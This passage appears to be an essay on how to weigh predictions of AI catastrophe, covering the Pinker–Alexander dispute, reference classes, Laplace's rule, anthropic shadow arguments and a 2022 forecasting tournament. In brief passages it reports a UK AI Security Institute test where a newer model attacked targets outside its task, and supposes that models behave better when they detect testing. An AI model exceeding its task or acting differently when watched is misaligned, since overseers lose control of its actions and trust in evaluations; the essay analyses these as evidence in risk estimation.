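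Some confident sceptics have a poor record on AI's abilities. In September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate, and Pinker declined in his open letter. Alexander replied on 6 October by going through Pinker's earlier statements. According to Alexander, Pinker began to doubt in 2019, around the time of GPT-2, that AI would become more intelligent.

Their disagreement was clearer in 2022, in a debate that also involved the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Marcus had noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 couldn't say how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and then add one. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4, released in 2023, could do the sum. That year Pinker pointed out that AIs couldn't work out that somebody alive in the morning and the evening was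 also alive in the afternoon, and wrote of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Models have improved a great deal since then.

Pinker conceded in his open letter that he had underestimated language models. According to IT之家, he also admitted that he hadn't expected AI companies to release products so recklessly.

Other sceptics made forecasts that were easier to check. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Bailey quotes approvingly for his advice against regulating AI, lost a bet that GPT language models would bring in less than $1 billion. On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions, running to 2050, about AI, self-driving cars and space travel, and promised to review them every January (Brooks 2023, *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*).

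Brooks was right that the excitement about self-driving cars in 2017 was far ahead of what companies could deliver, so enthusiasts have a record of failed predictions too. In his January 2024 review, he still maintained that nobody had deployed a self-driving car. Waymo was already carrying passengers without a driver, but its cars sometimes got remote help from people, so he counted them as human-assisted. Even when a forecast has a date, the two sides can dispute whether it came true if they disagree about what "deployed" means.

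Arguing that AI will kill us all because some sceptics underestimated it would be another coffeepocalypse argument. Alexander noticed a version of this on his own side. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who warns about the risks, likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how to start one. Alexander had enjoyed the story as a lesson in humility, but he later decided that it proves as little about superintelligence as the coffee example does.

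People who predicted that AI would stop improving at GPT-3 or GPT-4 were wrong, and they would now need a reason to expect it to stop at the next model. Their errors weaken one reassurance, that AI will soon stop improving and stay too weak to do much harm. Pinker's main argument is that doomsday scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, and he could be right about that even if he had been wrong about every model since GPT-2.

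### What would count as a failed AI warning

Pinker's second reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), addressed the forecasts of his opponent, Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. In one ending of that scenario, published in April 2025, an AI exterminates humanity. In late November 2026, Pinker noted that 2027 was about six weeks away and was the authors' "modal (most likely) year".

This makes the forecast sound more testable than it is. According to a clarification quoted in Palladium, 2027 was the authors' most likely year for the arrival of AGI, and their median dates ranged from 2028 to 2032. The extermination in the scenario happens in mid-2030, so people being alive at the end of 2027 wouldn't contradict anything in *AI 2027*. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, the authors will have missed their most likely year but not their medians.

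Other warnings also include dates. Pessimists Archive quotes Yudkowsky's remark that children conceived in 2022 have only "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. Hinton predicted in 2023 that AI would become smarter than people within 5 to 20 years. When Coxon resigned in September 2026, he wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of this within ten years at more than 10%, and Hinton told the BBC that the figure was "not unreasonable".

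| Claim | When to check | What it would mean if nothing had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky on children conceived in 2022 | About 2028 | Little, since he gave them a fair chance |
| Coxon on the end of the decade | 2030 | Very little, since he wrote only that AI "could" kill everyone |
| *AI 2027* on the arrival of AGI | End of 2032 | An outcome to which each author gave at most an even chance |
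| Hubinger on extinction | 2036 | Very little, since he may have thought survival almost 90% likely |
| Hinton on AI smarter than people | 2043 | His forecast failed |

Unlike forecasts about AI's abilities, most warnings about extinction can't clearly fail. If Hubinger's figure is exactly 10%, the chance of ten years without extinction is 90%. For a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1%, it is 99.9%. Surviving the decade would be only 1.1 times as likely on the sceptic's view, so it would be almost no evidence against Hubinger's. It would be much stronger evidence against a forecaster who claimed a 90% chance of extinction by 2036, because survival would be ten times as likely on the sceptic's view as on the forecaster's.

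A better test is to ask what each side expects to see before any catastrophe. If the warnings are right about the mechanism, more capable models should more often do harmful things that nobody asked for, unless developers improve the safeguards. Some models should also behave better when they can tell they are being tested. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task far more often than an earlier model did. This fits the first prediction, but two models and one kind of test aren't enough to establish a trend.

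Both sides could say now how much particular results would change their estimates. Someone who expects catastrophe might agree to halve their estimate of its probability if, by the end of 2029, the leading models strayed outside their tasks in fewer than one in a thousand runs of a fixed set of tests, including tests the models couldn't distinguish from real work. A sceptic who thinks intelligence brings no desire to dominate could agree to double theirs if the rate kept rising with each generation of models despite better safeguards.

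## Choosing comparison cases and turning them into probabilities

Hubinger's estimate of 10% and a sceptic's estimate of 0.1% differ by a factor of 100, and ten years without a catastrophe would hardly bring them closer. A base rate could give both sides a common starting point, but AI belongs to several groups of past cases, and each group has a different rate.

### The reference class problem

The Victorian logician John Venn imagined an Englishman with tuberculosis who is thinking of moving to Madeira. Suppose that nine in ten English people get worse there, but nine in ten people with tuberculosis get better. The man belongs to both groups, so we would put his chance of benefiting at 10% or 90%, depending on which group we use. The natural solution is to look at English people with tuberculosis, but if only two of them have ever gone, their results provide almost no evidence.

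Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Many saw it mainly as an objection to frequentism, the view that a probability is a frequency in some class. Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it also affects every rival view that gives real guidance on what to believe. Someone who treats probabilities as degrees of belief still has to decide which frequencies should guide those beliefs. Hájek's partial remedy is to make every probability conditional. The probability of catastrophe given that AI is a new technology can then differ from the probability given that it is a rival intelligence, without contradiction. He accepts that this leaves open which of them to act on.

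Insurers face the same problem but can manage it, because they price thousands of policies and can check whether dividing drivers by age or by postcode gives better forecasts. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem across many predictions but can't solve it for an individual case. The arrival of transformative AI is an individual case, so that limit would apply to it.

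### A survey of comparison classes

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected six reference classes for superhuman AGI. For each class, he estimated how often its members cause extinction, what share of resources they capture, or both. Four of his estimates show how much the classes differ.

| Comparison class | Outcome | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies that people might have feared would end humanity | Human extinction | 0 of 10 categories |
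| Inventions that looked able to transform the world | They did | About 18% |
| Large animal species that met humans | The species died out | 50% |
| Extinction threats that scientists can roughly quantify, such as asteroids | Human extinction within 50 years | About 0.005% |

The second row is relevant to the limits argument because it concerns whether AI will be transformative. The probabilities in the other rows, which are relevant to warnings of extinction, range from almost zero to 50%.

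Defining a single class leaves just as much room for choice. Humans may have wiped out half of all large animal species, but other clever animals haven't done anything similar. The average falls to 6.25% per species if the class is "great apes", which has eight living species, and to 0.1% if it is "primates", which has about 450. Freitas-Groff gave all three versions some weight.

He also had to decide how fast an AI would act. Humans took thousands of years to wipe out the large animals, and if an AI acted at that pace, the risk in the first 50 years would be close to zero. But if the pace depends on the amount of computation, an AI could get through the equivalent of human history within those 50 years. He gave the two assumptions equal weight.

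His remaining classes were governments and corporations, consumer products with serious defects, and the AI systems of the time. He thought he could learn little about extinction from the last two. His estimates for product defects ranged from about 2 in 10 billion to 58.5%, depending on whether he counted deaths or any recall of a car model. To estimate the chance that an AI system kills 8 billion people, he fitted curves to at most a few dozen recorded incidents. Some curves gave a chance of zero, and others gave between about 1 in 43,000 and 1 in 10,000 per year. None of the curves passed a statistical test of fit.

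### What the survey found

The overall result was a probability of human extinction from AGI by 2070 of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. The arithmetic mean of the estimates was about 4%, while their geometric mean, which is much more sensitive to very small numbers, was about 0.03%. For 10% and 0.001%, for example, the arithmetic mean is 5% and the geometric mean is 0.1%. The choice of average therefore changes the answer about a hundredfold, as much as the gap between Hubinger and the sceptic.

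Freitas-Groff's estimates of the share of today's human resources that AGI would control range from 5% to 60%, with averages of 16% and 26%. These figures are harder to interpret because they partly reflect the resources that governments and corporations hold, and governments spend much of their money on the people they tax. A 20% share of resources also differs from a 20% chance of a takeover, and he acknowledges that his figures mix shares with probabilities.

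He calls the exercise rough and non-academic and says it depends on many subjective decisions. He expects the comparison with feared technologies to give too high a probability, because it ignores everything else known about human survival, and the comparison with asteroids and similar threats to give too low a probability, because an asteroid doesn't pursue goals. Critics of such surveys complain of "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the class that supports its view. He answers that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which ones a person has to rely on to reach a high or low number. The survey does this well, since it shows that anyone with an estimate above 10% is probably relying on the comparison with humans and other animals, or on arguments from outside the survey.

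### Laplace's rule

The track-record argument needs a way to turn a list of false alarms into a probability. The usual one is Laplace's rule of succession. Suppose every warning in the class has the same unknown chance p of coming true, and that all values of p from 0 to 1 seem equally likely at the start. The chance of n false warnings in a row is (1 − p)^n, which averages 1/(n + 1) over all values of p. The chance of n false warnings followed by a true one averages 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)). Dividing the second average by the first gives the chance that the next warning is true:

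1/(n + 2)

The rule starts from a 50% chance before any warnings have been checked, which few people would accept for human extinction. Freitas-Groff instead used the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to values of p near 0 and 1 and leads to 1/(2n + 2). The last column of the table is for a person who starts at 1% and holds that view as firmly as if it came from 100 earlier cases.

| False warnings, none true | Laplace | Jeffreys | Starting at 1% |
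|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% |
| 30 | 3.1% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

With ten cases, the estimated probability depends more on the starting assumption than on the record. A clean record of ten is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because if each feared technology had a 37% chance of ending humanity, there would still be a 1% chance of surviving all ten.

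The result also depends on what counts as one case. Freitas-Groff got 4.5% for the first ten years after a threatening invention when he grouped similar inventions into 10 categories, and 0.5% when he counted about 91 inventions separately. Warnings raise the same problem. Suppose a list has 100 failed warnings about only five dangers, 20 for each. If population growth doesn't cause a worldwide famine, all 20 warnings of that famine fail together. Laplace's rule gives 1% if each warning counts as a case and 14% if each danger does.

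Both counts give every warning equal weight. Suppose that 27 of 30 false warnings predicted a shortage, which rising prices helped to correct, and only three concerned a technology that might act against its makers. Counting all 30 gives a probability of 3%, while counting only the relevant three gives 20%. Someone who counts each failed shortage forecast as a tenth of a closely matching case has the equivalent of 5.7 cases, which gives 13%. There is no rule for choosing this weight, which depends on why each forecast failed.

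### Adding evidence about AI itself

A base rate is meant to be a starting point, which is then adjusted for new evidence using Bayes' rule. The rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 3.1%, or 1 in 32, is the same as odds of 1 to 31. The updated odds are the original odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the warning were true than if it were false.

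The UK AI Security Institute found that a newer model attacked targets outside its task more often than an older one. Someone might think this result is three times as likely if warnings about losing control of AI are sound as it would be if they weren't. Their odds that the warnings are sound would then rise from 1:31 to 3:31, and the probability from 3.1% to 8.8%. The next table repeats this calculation for other starting points and strengths of evidence.

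| Starting point | Evidence 3 times as likely if the warning is false | Evidence 3 times as likely if it is true | Evidence 10 times as likely if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3% (10 false warnings) | 2.9% | 21% | 48% |
| 3.1% (30 false warnings) | 1.1% | 8.8% | 24% |
| 1.0% (100 false warnings) | 0.3% | 2.9% | 9.0% |

Someone who counts 100 false alarms and then sees fairly strong evidence of danger ends up with a probability of 9%, close to the starting estimate of someone who counts ten false alarms and has seen no such evidence. A long list of failed prophecies therefore justifies asking the next forecaster for more evidence, but not ignoring that evidence.

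Two mistakes are easy to make here. One is to count related evidence several times. If three laboratories report similar misbehaviour, tripling the odds for each report raises the probability from 3.1% to 47%. But if the models misbehaved because of the same flaw in how companies train them, the second and third reports add little, and the probability should stay much closer to the 8.8% that one report gives. The other mistake is to use the same fact both to choose the comparison class and to adjust the estimate. Someone who picks the comparison with humans and other animals because AI could pursue its own goals can't then raise the estimate again for that reason.

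The likelihood ratio comes from a judgment about how AI systems work, not from a record of past cases. Two people who agree on the base rate can therefore still reach very different probabilities, but they will at least know that they disagree about the ratio.

### Which warnings people remember

Adding one true warning to a list of 30 false ones would roughly double the probability given by Laplace's rule, from 3.1% to 6.1%. Lists of failed prophecies leave out true warnings by design. People may also forget true warnings more easily, because failed prophets make good stories, whereas when a warning comes true people mostly remember the disaster.

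In 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead poisoning from petrol would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded fuel before the public and the government noticed. That is roughly what happened, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped only in 2021. In June 2002 the New Orleans newspaper *The Times-Picayune* ran a series, "Washing Away", which described how a major hurricane could flood the city and trap residents who had no cars. Hurricane Katrina did both in August 2005.

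Suppose 20 of 100 warnings come true, and people later remember half of the false ones but only a tenth of the true ones. They would remember 40 false warnings and two true ones, so the success rate would appear to be about 5% instead of 20%.

The distortion can also make warnings look more reliable than they are. After a disaster, journalists look for somebody who predicted it, and with enough forecasters they will usually find one. Most false alarms are too dull to be remembered. To measure how often warnings come true, a researcher would have to collect them without knowing how they turned out, for example by taking every forecast of disaster from a few newspapers in 1970, and then check each one. Without such a sample, we don't even know whether the overall bias makes warnings look more or less reliable.

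### Extinctions that nobody could record

No list of past forecasts can include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this selection effect makes people systematically underestimate the rate of events that could wipe out all observers, such as asteroid impacts and the largest volcanic eruptions.

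In their simplest model, such an event happens with probability P, and observers survive it with probability Q. Suppose P is 50%, Q is 10% and there are 1,000 planets. An eruption happens on 500 of them and leaves survivors on only 50. Observers also remain on the 500 planets without an eruption, so only 50 of the 550 planets with observers, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. Observers who take 9% as the risk underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so in the extreme case Ćirković and colleagues would put no confidence in the historical record.

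Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that survivors see fewer disasters than actually happen. But he says that having survived is also evidence that the risk is low, and that this overlooked effect cancels the first. Adding 1,000 quieter planets where P is only 10% shows the cancellation.

| | Quiet planets (P = 10%) | Dangerous planets (P = 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| No eruption | 900 | 500 |
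| Eruption with survivors | 10 | 50 |
| No survivors | 90 | 450 |

An observer who finds no trace of an eruption is on one of 900 quiet planets or 500 dangerous ones, so the odds favour a quiet planet by 1.8 to 1. An astronomer watching from a safe distance would get the same odds by comparing a 90% chance of no eruption with a 50% chance, so the observer's own survival hasn't distorted the result. It would do so only if the observer took survival for granted and compared the shares of survivors who find no trace, which are 900 out of 910 on quiet planets and 500 out of 550 on dangerous ones. That gives odds of just 1.09 to 1, because it ignores the greater number of survivors on quiet planets, 910 to 550, or 1.65 to 1. Multiplying 1.09 by 1.65 restores the odds of 1.8 to 1.

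The disagreement is about whether people may treat their own survival as evidence, given that they could never have observed the alternative. Thomas compares this with fishing. If a net has six-inch holes, catching only large fish is no evidence about small ones. But if someone designed the net to catch every fish in that pond, the holes are evidence that the pond has no small fish. The angler couldn't have caught a small fish in either case, so she should judge by the evidence she has, whether or not she could have had different evidence. The forum post *Against Anthropic Shadow* also concludes that the simple estimate is probably fine, though its author worries about having missed something, since many clever people disagree.

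Thomas has the better argument, and the track-record argument works only if he is right. Suppose humanity has faced 30 real dangers, each with a 10% chance of ending it. The chance of surviving all of them would be about 4%, so our survival is fairly strong evidence that the dangers were smaller. If survival were not evidence, a record of 30 false extinction warnings would not be evidence either, and the estimate from Laplace's rule would stay at 50% however long the list became.

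Humanity's survival so far is evidence mainly about natural dangers, which people have faced throughout their history. The record for nuclear weapons is short and includes near misses, and there is no record for transformative AI, which nobody has built yet.

### How well base rates work

Psychologists have good evidence that people neglect useful comparison cases. In a 1993 paper, Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo described a team, including Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One of them then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years. The team ended up taking eight years. Kahneman and Lovallo called a forecast based on a project's details the inside view, and one based on the results of similar projects the outside view. They thought the outside view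 was much more likely to be realistic.

Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments support the use of base rates. He and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the best forecasters usually start from a base rate and then adjust it. In a 2016 study, Welton Chang and colleagues found that about an hour of training, which included lessons on comparison classes, made forecasts 6 to 11% more accurate. The training also taught other techniques, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to base rates. Most of the questions concerned political and economic events within about a year, many of which had plenty of precedents.

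AI has far fewer comparison cases. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, opens *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) with someone's claim that forecasters must use the outside view for an AGI takeoff because nobody has ever seen one. He thinks this is backwards, since the outside view would work much better if there had been many takeoffs to learn from.

He objected mainly to the phrase "outside view", which people had begun to use for extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias and even dismissing an idea because it sounded like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. The research supports reference classes, but the shared name gives the other methods undeserved credibility. He therefore asked people to drop the phrase and name the method they are using. He also distinguished a reference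 class from an analogy, which can rest on fewer cases and looser similarities.

One reviewer of the post replied that misuse is a poor reason to abandon a useful concept, and that in his experience "taboo outside view" had become a slogan that made discussions worse. Another reader found the phrase helpful for distinguishing arguments based on patterns from arguments based on mechanisms. The reviewer may be right about the term, but Kokotajlo's distinction is useful for sorting the arguments in this field. The published comparisons of Yudkowsky with Ehrlich are analogies to a single case, so studies of base rates don't make them more credible.

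### Disputes about AI as disputes about history

If evidence can't settle which comparison is right, people must be choosing on other grounds. Fisher and Severini argue that people who expect AI to transform society and people who doubt it disagree mainly about how history works, not about the technology. They focus on three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and what path technological progress follows in the long run. They conclude that AI researchers have no special authority on such questions and that public debate should draw on a wider range of experts.

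These disputes are old. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling and turned this into a general "Law of Acceleration". He later extended the law to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Forty years before Adams, Jevons had concluded from similar coal figures that growth had to stop. The two men disagreed because they made different assumptions about future growth, which the data couldn't settle.

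Fisher and Severini are right about the choice of comparison class, but they understate how much facts about the technology can change people's minds. Pinker revised his opinion of language models because of what the models could do, not because his view of history had changed. Disagreement about the past probably matters most where tests of current systems are least informative, such as when predicting the effects of machines far more capable than today's.

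### The forecasting tournament of 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, asked 169 people to estimate the risk of human extinction. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-term questions, and the other 80 were mostly experts on particular dangers. They worked for several months and earned rewards for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. The next table gives their median forecasts for AI.

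| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |

The experts' figure for extinction was about eight times as high as the superforecasters', and months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. Some of the gap may be a selection effect, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to become experts on its dangers. Superforecasters have a better general record, but no one has a record of forecasting extinctions, and the questions superforecasters trained on were much closer to ordinary politics.

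The institute could check some of the shorter-term forecasts in 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On four measures, including tests of mathematics and general knowledge, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%. The superforecasters' median date for an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

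This doesn't show that the experts are right about extinction. Across all the questions the institute could check, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants with better short-term forecasts didn't give consistently higher or lower probabilities of extinction.

The error about AI progress also affects only part of the estimate. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38% by giving a 40% chance that AI powerful enough to kill everyone exists before 2100, and a 0.95% chance that it then does so. Learning that AI is progressing faster than expected might raise the first number to 100%, but the overall estimate would still be only 0.95%, less than a third of the experts' 3%. Earlier arrival would leave more years before 2100 for something to go wrong, so the second number should rise a little too. To reach 3%, the superforecaster would have to change their mind about how such an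 AI would behave and whether people could stop it, and the mathematics results are hardly any evidence about either.
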